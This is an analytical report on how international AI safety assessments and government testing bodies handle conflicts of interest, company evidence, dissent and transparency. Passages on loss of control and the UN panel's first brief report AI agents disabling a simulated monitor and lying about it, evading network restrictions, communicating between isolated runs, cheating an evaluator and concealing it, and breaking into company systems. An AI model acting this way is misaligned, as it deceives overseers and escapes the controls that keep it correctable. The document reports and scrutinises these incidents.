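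A reader can use these lists to look for overlaps. At least five of the civil society reviewers, including the Carnegie Endowment and the Alan Turing Institute, each employ one of the writers. The report lists NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, under civil society. A chart of AI agents comes from a survey led by Stephen Casper, a member of the writing group, and another chart comes from the institute that hosts most of the secretariat. None of this is improper, since good assessors often cite their own work.

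The lists don't include shareholdings, consulting work or research grants. Under the principles, interests should be transparent, but there is no form for declaring them and nobody to decide when a conflict is serious enough to exclude someone. The IPCC has both a form and someone to make that decision, although it keeps the completed forms secret. The European Commission publishes the declarations of the experts on its scientific panel on AI, so some AI experts are clearly willing to accept publication.

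Bengio's own work shows why naming an employer isn't always enough. The cover pages list LawZero among his affiliations, a non-profit he founded to build AI systems that make predictions but do not pursue goals. The section on loss of control describes this approach, without mentioning LawZero, as a way to create AI that is "trustworthy by design" and could help oversee less reliable systems. Under the IPCC's definitions, this might count as a scientific opinion rather than a conflict of interest, but a sentence about the connection would have let readers judge for themselves.

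Little is public about the report's funding. The British government provides the secretariat, but the report's principles have no rule on disclosing funding, and the 2026 edition's account of how it was made gives no budget and does not identify which contributors were paid.

### Evidence from companies

The principles accept sources that no journal has reviewed, provided they are "high-quality", a term they don't define. The 2026 edition adds a useful safeguard: its reference list marks with an asterisk any paper that a for-profit AI company published or that has more than half its authors at such a company.

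For instance, the International AI Safety Report cites five sources for the claim that leading models are starting to detect when someone is testing them. Two have asterisks, and both are documents in which a company describes its own model. A reader who distrusts the companies can set those two aside and still have three sources.

The asterisk doesn't cover all work with company ties. It leaves out papers with half their authors at a company and university studies that a company paid for. The writers also applied the rule unevenly. The paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of molecules, has no asterisk, although almost all its authors worked for Google DeepMind or its sister company Isomorphic Labs. The omission probably doesn't affect any conclusion, but a reader who relies on the asterisks would take the paper for independent work.

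### Reviewers' comments and corrections

When the UK government announced the principles, it said that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired them. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, but the principles do not require this. According to the 2026 edition, the writers consider reviewers' feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate", but its description of the review doesn't mention publishing the comments or replies.

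Outsiders know that OpenAI commented on a draft about the risks of products like its own, but not what changes it requested or whether the writers agreed to them. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official page for the first full edition, claims that industry and government had no influence over the content. The next sentence praises the "valuable input" of industry leaders. Both statements could be true if "influence" means control, but only the comments and replies could show whether the writers conceded anything important.

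The principles also have no procedure for handling errors. Most chapters of the 2026 edition describe what has changed since January 2025, but these passages cover new evidence, such as experiments published during the year. If a claim disappears between editions, readers can't easily tell whether the facts changed or the earlier writers were wrong, a distinction the IPCC's error protocol makes.

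Two days after the launch, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report revised its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and included a notice telling readers about the change. The rules do not require corrections to the report itself to be this clear.

### How members can dissent

The panel sees a near-final version of the report before publication. Members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, as Ireland did with its objection to the tone of the interim report.

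The procedures give this right only to panel members. The writers and senior advisers have no equivalent, although they include many of the people best able to write a technical dissent. Their views also differ widely. The 2026 senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic of such forecasts. This is good evidence that Bengio kept the promise to include a range of views. However, Yann LeCun, who has dismissed fears of extinction more harshly, is not a named contributor, and the lists don't show whether he was invited.

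According to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. This protects everyone who took part, but readers can't tell from it which paragraphs Hinton or Narayanan would have removed.

It is also unclear which procedures applied in 2026. The original procedures covered only the interim report and the first full edition, and the principles called for a review before any further reports. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the official page for the principles, records a new list of panel members in July 2025 but no new rules. Bengio still had ultimate responsibility for the second edition, so the main arrangement evidently continued.

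### Writing about loss of control

The 2026 edition's section on loss of control covers perhaps the most disputed question in the field. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible.

The International AI Safety Report states that some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome (citing six works) and that others find such catastrophes implausible (citing four). It attributes the disagreement to differing views on what future systems will be able to do, whether those systems will tend to use their abilities against people's wishes, and where people will deploy them. This follows the principles, which call for an account of where experts disagree and why.

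The International AI Safety Report also acknowledges where its evidence is weak. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some of the models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. The report calls such examples relatively simple and notes that they come from laboratories, where models usually failed in basic ways or were caught. It judged that the AI systems of late 2025 could not operate on their own for long enough to escape control. It found the evidence insufficient to determine whether the early signs will grow into a real danger.

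The section lacks any measure of how expert opinion divides. "Some experts" could mean a tenth of the field or most of it. It also doesn't use a scale of confidence or likelihood like the IPCC's, so a minister can't tell whether the writers think the risk is closer to one in ten or one in ten thousand. They may have had no good way to choose a number, but they could have reported a survey or a range of estimates.

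The report's summary of the dispute also leans slightly to one side. It calls loss of control a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Someone who thinks the scenario is implausible would not agree that its likelihood is simply uncertain. The section ends by saying that policymakers working on the problem "must prepare" for it. This may only describe their job, but it comes close to a recommendation, which the principles forbid.

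The section on jobs handles disagreement better. Economists disagree partly over whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. The report presents these assumptions alongside the data. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment. Several others found that employment had fallen since late 2022 among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Readers can see what to look for in next year's figures, which is harder for loss of control.

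### Critics and replies

Pouget and colleagues made the fullest criticism in 2024, after the interim report. They praised the report but thought it covered too little. It left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already affect large numbers of people, and it concentrated on risks when many countries care at least as much about the benefits. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. Two of the critics, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, later helped write the 2026 edition.

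The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and drops the 2025 edition's discussion of bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio explains in his foreword that his team consulted widely before narrowing the scope, that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the UN's panel, which he also co-chairs, can cover other matters. This is close to the division of work that Pouget and colleagues recommended, but a government that wants help with biased algorithms won't find it in this edition.

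The complaint about benefits has had less effect. The interim report's key findings, as listed in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, already began with AI's potential to improve people's lives. The 2026 executive summary acknowledges the benefits in one paragraph and explains that the report is about risks. A report on risks can reasonably spend most of its pages on them, provided nobody mistakes it for a full account of AI.

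Pouget and colleagues also objected that Britain had set the procedures unilaterally. According to the official page for the 2025 edition, however, the chair and the panel agreed them. Both accounts may be right if Britain drafted the procedures and the panel accepted them. In January 2025 the UK government promised to provide the secretariat until the countries agreed on a long-term international home. A year later most of the secretariat still worked for the British government, although Mila now shared the job and the report had its own website.

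### Publishing without the United States

Thirty countries supported the 2025 edition. Bengio counts 29 supporting the 2026 edition, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The missing country is the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers. A lawyer from its Commerce Department was still on the panel list in July 2025. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. Its reasons are unclear. It may have disliked the content, but it had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

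The other 29 countries, including China, India, Britain, France and Japan, each nominated someone to comment on drafts. They did not endorse the findings as governments endorse an IPCC summary, and according to the disclaimer, the text need not reflect their views. Claims that 30 countries "backed" the edition therefore overstate their support.

This was a drawback of letting scientists control the text. Under the IPCC's line-by-line approval process, the United States could have held up publication or weakened passages it disliked. Bengio didn't need anyone's consent and published on time. But any country on his panel can ignore his findings without contradicting itself, because it never approved them.

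The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an intermediate design for the UN's AI panel, in which an advisory council could amend the text and approve the final report, in each case by a two-thirds vote if it could not agree. On a council of 32, the size of Bengio's panel in 2026, it would have taken 11 governments to block an amendment or the report. Governments would have had more reason to stand by the result. But they could also have voted to tone down a finding that the evidence supported, and the writers would have had to wait for them to negotiate.

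Leaving the last word to a scientist seems the better choice for an annual report on a technology that changes within months. Government approval would take time and would be most likely to weaken the passages that affect governments' commercial or military interests. But giving one person so much authority makes it more important to record how he uses it. A chair who overrules a panel member may be defending the evidence or his own opinion, and unless the member asks for a footnote, outsiders won't know that the member was overruled.

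The secretariat already collects the panel's comments and could release them after the launch, so the need for speed doesn't justify keeping them private. Companies and officials might write more guarded comments if they expected publication, and the report's writers would have to spend time on replies fit for the public. A shorter record, listing the main objections from each government and company with the writers' answer to each, would avoid much of that work.

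## The UN Scientific Panel on AI

Bengio has less control over the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members work out the text together. He co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. All 193 UN member states could take part in creating the panel, so it has a stronger claim to legitimacy than a British-commissioned report. But Britain published procedures before its experts' first report, while the resolution that founded the UN panel left most of its procedures open.

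### What governments agreed

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. It calls for the panel to produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The report should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel may also issue shorter thematic briefs, form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and others discuss the panel's findings.

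During the negotiations, one draft from 2025 encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, and a later draft required it. The change matters because candidates with something to hide are the least likely to disclose it voluntarily. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, members must now disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. The FAQ doesn't specify whether anyone will publish these disclosures, who reads them, or which conflicts would bar a member from working on a subject.

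Governments left much else undecided. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they adopted a vague resolution because it was politically convenient. The resolution did not set out how the panel's rules of procedure and working methods would be decided. At the IPCC and the similar panel on biodiversity, a plenary of all member governments decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Oweke is unlikely to be hostile to the panel, since Ressa credits him with negotiating it into existence.

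One advantage of this vagueness is that, without a plenary, governments have no regular occasion to rewrite the panel's findings or bend its rules. But it has also left the members to work out many of their own procedures, and people who write the rules on their own conflicts of interest may be too lenient.

### Forty members from 2,600 applicants

The UN invited applications between 25 September and 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each place. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then proposed 40 people to the General Assembly, just enough to fill the panel, so governments had no alternative candidates to compare. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The other 74 member states abstained or did not vote, so the consensus of the previous August had not held completely.

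The UN's published selection criteria include expertise in AI or a related field, a mix of disciplines, a balance of regions and of men and women, and "due consideration" for governments' nominees. No country may have more than two members. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. But the FAQ doesn't explain who assessed the applications, how much a government's nomination counted, or why these 40 were chosen over the other 2,560 applicants. The IPCC's choice of authors has the same weakness.

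The preliminary report lists the members by country only. The *Panel Members* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on the UN's website, also describes their work, identifying Bengio, for example, as co-president of LawZero. It states that some members come from the private sector. They include Joëlle Barral, a research and engineering leader at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a researcher at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian aid and health, according to SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a Slovak news report.

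There are good reasons to include such people. Developers hold much of the evidence, and a panel of outsiders could easily misunderstand how companies build and test their models. As UN "experts on mission", all members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. But a salary or shares can affect someone's judgement even if nobody gives them instructions.

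### Three months of work

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The best account of what happened between the first meeting and the report is the co-chairs' briefing to the General Assembly on 19 June, available as an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

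The members chose seven themes, ranging from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, and formed a working group for each. They ranked the groups by how much they thought they could contribute to each. A volunteer kept each group on schedule but had no extra say in its decisions. All members could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. In April they met for three days in Madrid, where they settled the report's structure and set up a small editorial group to make urgent decisions, with at least one volunteer from each working group. Most members had two or three online meetings a week. Ressa said they had roughly a month to debate everything.

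The EU's representative asked how the panel settled real scientific disagreements and how the report would reflect them. Bengio answered that members looked for consensus and sometimes kept to points on which a sufficient majority agreed. In Madrid they had worried that one member might hold up the report over a single statement, so they gave everyone a chance to read the final text and sign off on it. Anyone who refused could have had the disagreement stated at the end of the report, but nobody did.

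This is a sensible rule, and it gives every member a right that the writers of the International AI Safety Report don't have. But it is unclear why no one used it. Perhaps 40 people from very different fields and countries agreed on nearly everything, as Ressa suggested when she said that consensus across national lines had been remarkably easy. Or the members may have removed or softened whatever they disagreed about before it reached the final text. Ressa's other remarks suggest the second explanation. She told governments that consensus has a drawback, that scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the report would therefore express the minimum of the panel's concern.

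If that is right, some members hold more alarming views than those in the report, and governments would surely like to know what those views are and how many members hold them. Other members may have wanted a more optimistic text. The disclaimer at the front doesn't clarify this, since it records only the members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

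### Who paid and who drafted

Under the resolution, the Secretary-General was to support the panel "within existing resources". At a press conference on the appointments, a journalist said the UN was running out of money and asked how it would pay for a new panel. Guterres replied that there would be many ways to find funds, according to the UN transcript. The panel has relied on donations. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says it could not have done its work without them. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for meetings like the one in Madrid.

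A panel that depends on a few donors and has to ask them for more has a reason to avoid offending them. An outsider can't judge how strong that reason is, because the report doesn't give the amounts or separate money from help in kind. Spain helped to lead the negotiations on the resolution, hosted the April meeting in Madrid and appears on the list of donors, but the report doesn't show whether it lent a conference room or paid for most of the panel's first year.

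The report is more open about its staff. It lists 21 people in the secretariat, with their employers and roles. The eight who handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications all work for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The secretariat's coordinator is Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for these technologies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments had been unwilling to give the secretariat to this office and had wanted to draw on other UN bodies as well. Other bodies, such as UNESCO and the UN human rights office, supplied nine rapporteurs, but the list doesn't include a description of their work.

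Three more people, all from the United Nations University, helped with editing and drafting. According to a footnote, they answer to the panel on the content and language of its reports, and to their university on administration. This is a useful safeguard, because someone writing about governments or donors should not have to please the office that raises the money. According to the same footnote, they must also meet the secretariat's deadlines and share their work with it, so the secretariat can see the text early even though it has no right to change it.

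The report is candid about the limits of its evidence. It lists seven areas where the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs and whether rules for AI work in practice. It also explains that the resolution kept the panel out of military matters. A reader who wants to check the panel's own work will miss several other things:

- the members' declarations of interests
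- the amounts and conditions of the donations
- the names of the members in each working group
- an explanation of how members searched for evidence and decided what to trust
- comments from outside reviewers, or any sign in the account of the process that outsiders reviewed the draft
- the points on which members disagreed.

The third item matters more than it may seem to. The executive summary's first example of a useful application is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which the panel says more than 3 million researchers use. Barral, who sits on the panel, is a Google DeepMind employee. AlphaFold would probably be on anybody's list of useful applications, and nothing suggests that she put it there, but a reader who knows where she works would reasonably want to know whether she worked on that passage. A list of the working groups would help answer that.

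### The critics from Umeå

A week after publication, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden made the fullest criticism of the panel's independence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that independence from both companies and governments is what makes the panel valuable, and that the panel has not explained how it is independent of either. They say they have no evidence of capture and do not doubt the members' integrity. They object that the panel asks the public to trust its members because they are scientists, which did not work for climate science.

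They are right that naming four donors tells the public where influence might come from, but not how much there could be or how the panel guards against it. They also find it awkward that three rich governments and a fund with roots in the technology industry support a panel that warns about the power of a few rich countries and firms.

Their case is weaker on independence from governments. They consider it unclear whether governments can filter the panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries. But according to the report's disclaimer, the panel had full discretion over the content. The UN also says that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. If those statements are true, governments cannot remove text from the panel's reports.

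Even if the panel writes its reports freely, governments could still influence which subjects it takes up. In June the EU proposed nine topics for thematic briefs. India's representative asked for equal attention to the benefits of AI and strict adherence to the mandate. The preliminary report ends with an offer to "take on new tasks as set by Member States".

Tucker and colleagues suspect that the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members influenced its choice of subjects. They think the report emphasizes the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which those members study, and says much less about the everyday harms of existing systems. This criticism is partly unfair. The executive summary's account of the risks begins with sexual abuse material, deepfakes and damage to mental health, and discusses catastrophe only in the next paragraph. Bengio also told the General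 Assembly that the panel as a whole had chosen the seven themes for their urgency and relevance to policy. But he did not explain which themes it had rejected or why, so the critics' request for a written account is reasonable.

Other commentators have found other slants in the panel's work. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI as machines that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who develop and train them. He thinks policies based on this definition will overlook those people's responsibility. However, he also quotes a passage in which the panel blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment, so it evidently does recognise their role. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the panel treats the spread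 of AI to poorer countries as desirable, and that this is a political judgement even if each piece of evidence is sound.

India wanted more about benefits, the Umeå researchers wanted less about catastrophe, and McNeil doubts that spreading AI is a benefit. These varied criticisms don't show that the panel struck the right balance, because people can also disagree about a report that is wrong. If the panel explained how members picked their subjects and definitions, all of these critics would have something more definite to argue with.

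### Evidence from the companies again

The critique's sharpest point is that the panel warns that developers run many of the tests of their own models, but then relies on figures from developers, or from groups close to them, without explaining how it allows for this. One of the critics' examples is weak. The estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling seems to come from METR, which is not a developer. A better example is the figure for AlphaFold's users, which the executive summary gives without a source.

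The panel could easily have reduced the problem by marking company papers with an asterisk, as the International AI Safety Report does. Its reference list instead mixes documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with journal articles and does not mark them. The list also contains fewer distinct sources than its 386 entries suggest, because the 2026 edition of Bengio's other report appears twice and the same OECD volume on schools appears three times. These duplicates are probably the result of seven groups working in a hurry, but they matter a little because an official who sees two reference numbers behind a claim will assume that there are two sources.

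### Five proposals

Tucker and colleagues end with five proposals:

1. Publish a method for reaching conclusions, including how the panel sets priorities, what counts as consensus and what happens to minority views.
2. Publish a record of the work, with summaries of meetings, the evidence that people submitted and the replies to experts' comments.
3. Where there is no consensus, set out the competing views and how strong the evidence is for each.
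4. Publish all members' interests and the amounts and conditions of all funding, and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest that can keep members away from a subject.
5. Pay for the panel from a common pool so that no donor's money is tied to a particular report, and separate the scientific work from the UN office that runs the secretariat.

The first would take very little work, since Bengio had already described much of the method aloud to the General Assembly. Somebody still has to write it down, fill the gaps and publish it where people will find it.

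The second is harder because the panel has members from China, Iran, Russia and the United States, and some of them could get into trouble at home for what they say in a meeting. Ressa told the General Assembly that her own government had tried to jail her and that she used to receive an average of 90 hate messages an hour. Minutes that leave out the speakers' names, like SAGE's, would protect members while still showing which questions they found difficult.

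The third proposal is compatible with the panel's search for consensus, because the panel describes its mandate under the resolution as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". The critics overstate the problem slightly. They quote the report as noting that "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members objected to something. The actual sentence is that no member is *expected* to endorse every point. Still, a reader of either version can't find out what anyone objected to.

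Panel members who want to publish their own interests could presumably do so now, so the critics are too generous to the panel when they say that the fourth and fifth proposals depend on governments and the UN Secretariat. Pooling the money would stop a donor from paying for a brief on its favourite subject, but with only four donors, the panel would still have to worry about losing any one of them.

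The critique discloses that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that the website that published the article has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Neither connection seems to have softened the criticism. The disclosures take up only a few lines, and readers can take them into account.

### Three ways to handle declarations

At the June briefing, before the report came out, the EU's representative asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members have ties to big technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa listed the safeguards: disclosures that members keep up to date, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. She said that when someone is worried about undue influence, members raise it and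 are "very transparent about it among the panel".

That may well work, but it provides transparency for only 40 people. Tucker and colleagues compare the arrangement with those of three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, puts its experts' individual forms in a public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential and has a standing committee review them.

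| Body | Who can see the interests | What an outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, in a searchable database | That the forms are complete |
| World Health Organization | The public, before a meeting or report | That the forms are complete and that nothing relevant is missing from what is disclosed |
| IPCC | A committee, in confidence | That the forms are complete and that the committee acts on them properly |

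As Ressa describes it, the UN panel is most similar to the IPCC. The IPCC's process is easier to trust, however, because the IPCC has published its conflict-of-interest policy. Outsiders can't read an author's completed form, but they can find out what questions it contains and how the IPCC handles a conflict.

The critics prefer the database, and they are probably right for this panel. The panel can issue a brief at short notice on any subject, including a single company, so interests that seemed irrelevant in February may matter in September. A database would let anyone look them up immediately. The advantage of disclosure before each report is that somebody has to work out which interests bear on the subject, and few readers would go through 40 forms to do this themselves. The panel could do both with little extra work by keeping the forms online and adding a paragraph on the relevant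 interests to each brief.

There are reasons for confidentiality too. Some good candidates would refuse to publish their investments, and those from countries with little respect for the law might put themselves at risk by revealing what they own. A form that asked for the names of companies but not the sums invested could partly address this. Even if disclosures were published, someone would still need the power to exclude a member, because people who receive a disclosure tend to discount biased advice too little, as the coin-jar experiment found. Tucker and colleagues also call disclosure alone insufficient.

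### The first brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It was about incidents between May and July 2026 in which AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

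The brief improves on the preliminary report in some ways. Its web page lists the main evidence as disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research, so readers know how much comes from the companies. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates at the same address and keep earlier versions listed there. Readers will be able to compare versions to see what changed, although a dated list of corrections would make this easier. The preliminary report would benefit from the same arrangement because it contains a mistaken figure for new jobs.

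The panel published its brief before editing it because world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly. On balance, the panel was right to hurry, though critics could call this another case of a scientific body following a political calendar. The incident was only about two months old, and an edited brief in November would have reached far fewer of its intended readers.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI should have worded its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), more carefully. It announces that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is easy to quote and much stronger than the description of the brief in the next paragraph. According to that description, the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen later, and it does not predict a severe loss of control.

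The press release also quotes Bengio, who says the incident raises serious questions about how companies currently train AI agents. Many researchers would agree with him. But his organisation, LawZero, is trying to build AI in a different way, and the press release introduces him only as the panel's co-chair and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. At least two other members have ties to the subject through their employers. Tadesse works for Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, and Barral works for Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors. A paragraph on relevant interests would cover ties like these and state whether Tadesse or Barral had any part in the brief.

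Four days after the brief came out, the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation into the panel. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, and the headline names OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN's reported acknowledgement of "conflicts" would be important if officials found that a member or donor had a real conflict, but much less so if they only confirmed that members had declared some interests, as the rules require. Readers can't tell which happened from one quoted word in a headline, or whether the ties affected anything the panel wrote. If the declarations and the amounts of the donations were public, readers could use them to judge how serious the allegation is.

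## Government bodies that test or review AI models

The UN panel does not test models itself, so its brief on the OpenAI incident relied on the companies' disclosures and METR's investigation. Some governments employ people to test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of Britain's science ministry and sometimes examines a model before the public can use it. Few outsiders get such a close look, so everyone else depends on what AISI chooses to publish.

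### Access by agreement

AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, so it relies on the continued cooperation of leading developers, who agreed around the time of the Bletchley Park summit to work with governments on testing their next models. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) sets out its publication policy and explains how it chooses models. It can't test them all, so it concentrates on those it thinks most likely to have dangerous abilities, judging partly by how much computing power went into training them. AISI gives feedback but doesn't guarantee its accuracy or certify any model as safe, and the developer decides whether to release the model.

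Under the policy, AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the results. It aims to publish "a select portion" of those results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. AISI doesn't explain who selects the results or whether a developer can object. If it publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the model, found nothing worth reporting, or found something it felt unable to publish.

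That is a thin policy for a body whose founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, promised "publicly accountable evaluations". But the document also argued that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge, so AISI was always going to keep some of its work secret.

The terms of access also affect how much a test result shows. Before release, developers have given outside testers anything from no access to more than 20 working days. A tester with a few days mostly has to run its existing tests, while one with a month can design new ones for the model. Testers can also find more if the developer tells them about its safeguards and its own test results. Someone who reads that AISI found no danger would want to know how long it had access to the model and what the developer told it.

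### What AISI published about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and considered the model too dangerous for general release. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. AISI had early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and could compare Anthropic's claims about the model's hacking skills with its own measurements. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives readers a good deal of information:

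- AISI used two types of task. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system to find a hidden "flag". The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. A separate paper describes it in more detail.
- The model made ten attempts at The Last Ones, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI averaged the results of the harder challenges over five runs.
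- Mythos Preview completed the whole network attack in three of the ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On expert-level challenges, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.
- It failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack involving industrial control systems. AISI warns that this doesn't show the model is bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers in the simulation.
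- AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, which had no active defenders. The model also paid no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concludes that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems, and can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

AISI gives the number of attempts, so readers can work out how much luck may have mattered. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version AISI tested in May completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. More than a third of the time, two equally good models with nine successes between them would differ by at least that much. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts,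 so it was probably better, but it is hard to say by how much.

The token budgets also help readers interpret the results. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more might succeed more often. AISI gave some older models only 10 million tokens for The Last Ones, and readers who know this can compare the models at the same budget.

AISI also doesn't give the number of expert-level challenges, so the model's 73% score could come from reliably solving eight out of 11. Without transcripts of the attempts, outsiders can't check whether the model ever succeeded by exploiting a mistake in the simulation. Nor does AISI state how long it had the model, whether Anthropic's safeguards were on, or whether Anthropic read the report before publication. Epoch AI later compiled all the public evidence it could find to try to work out whether Mythos was a big leap,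 and missing details such as the number of challenges make that kind of analysis harder.

### Sharing the software but not the questions

AISI has been more open with its tools. In 2024 it released Inspect, a software library for assessing particular abilities of a model and producing a score. Say reports in *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* that Inspect is free to use under an open-source licence. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* describes it as the first such platform that a state-backed body had led and released for wider use.

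An Inspect test combines a set of tasks, the instructions and tools that the model receives, and a rule for scoring its answers. AISI can share the software that runs these tests while keeping dangerous tasks secret. Outsiders can then look for faults in the code, such as a scoring rule that rejects a correct answer because of an extra space. They can also run a public test on two models with the same software, so that software differences don't distort the comparison. Another country's institute could write its own secret hacking tasks and run them with Inspect. If it ranked the models as AISI did, that would be decent evidence that neither set of tasks was badly flawed.

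But readers can't tell from Inspect's software whether AISI's private "expert-level" tasks are really that hard, or whether the answer key is right. Inspect can also give different results with different settings. AISI doesn't say in its report on Mythos Preview whether it used Inspect.

### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

The danger of misuse is the best reason to withhold test content, such as the record of a working attack or questions about how to grow a pathogen. But AISI has shown that it can report on such tests safely. In 2024 it disclosed, without printing the questions, that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years. Publishing the number of hacking challenges would be no more dangerous than publishing the number of microbiology questions. Some of AISI's other tests contain nothing harmful. In one, a model advised a teenager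 who liked French and history to become a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent, and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. The danger of misuse can't justify a general rule that keeps the methods of tests like this confidential.

The risk of contamination justifies keeping test questions private, but not withholding the number of questions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a possible example of contamination in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. CAISI quotes a claim that the model's coding ability falls between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a software test that CAISI had written and kept uncontaminated, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Contamination of the public tests would produce this gap, but CAISI's test may also suit some models better than others, and outsiders can't rule that out while the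 test stays private.

AISI's concern about manipulation goes further, since a developer that knew the scoring rules could train a model to satisfy them without seeing the questions. Neither concern applies once AISI retires a test. AISI already expects simulated networks without defences to become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models from one another, so it could eventually publish The Last Ones, one of these networks, in full.

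Developers also have legitimate secrets. A tester may learn details of a model's training data or safeguards that rivals could copy or attackers could exploit. But AISI's policy doesn't define "proprietary", whereas EU food law lists what a company may keep secret and requires it to give reasons. A model's score on AISI's own test is hardly a trade secret, even if the developer dislikes it.

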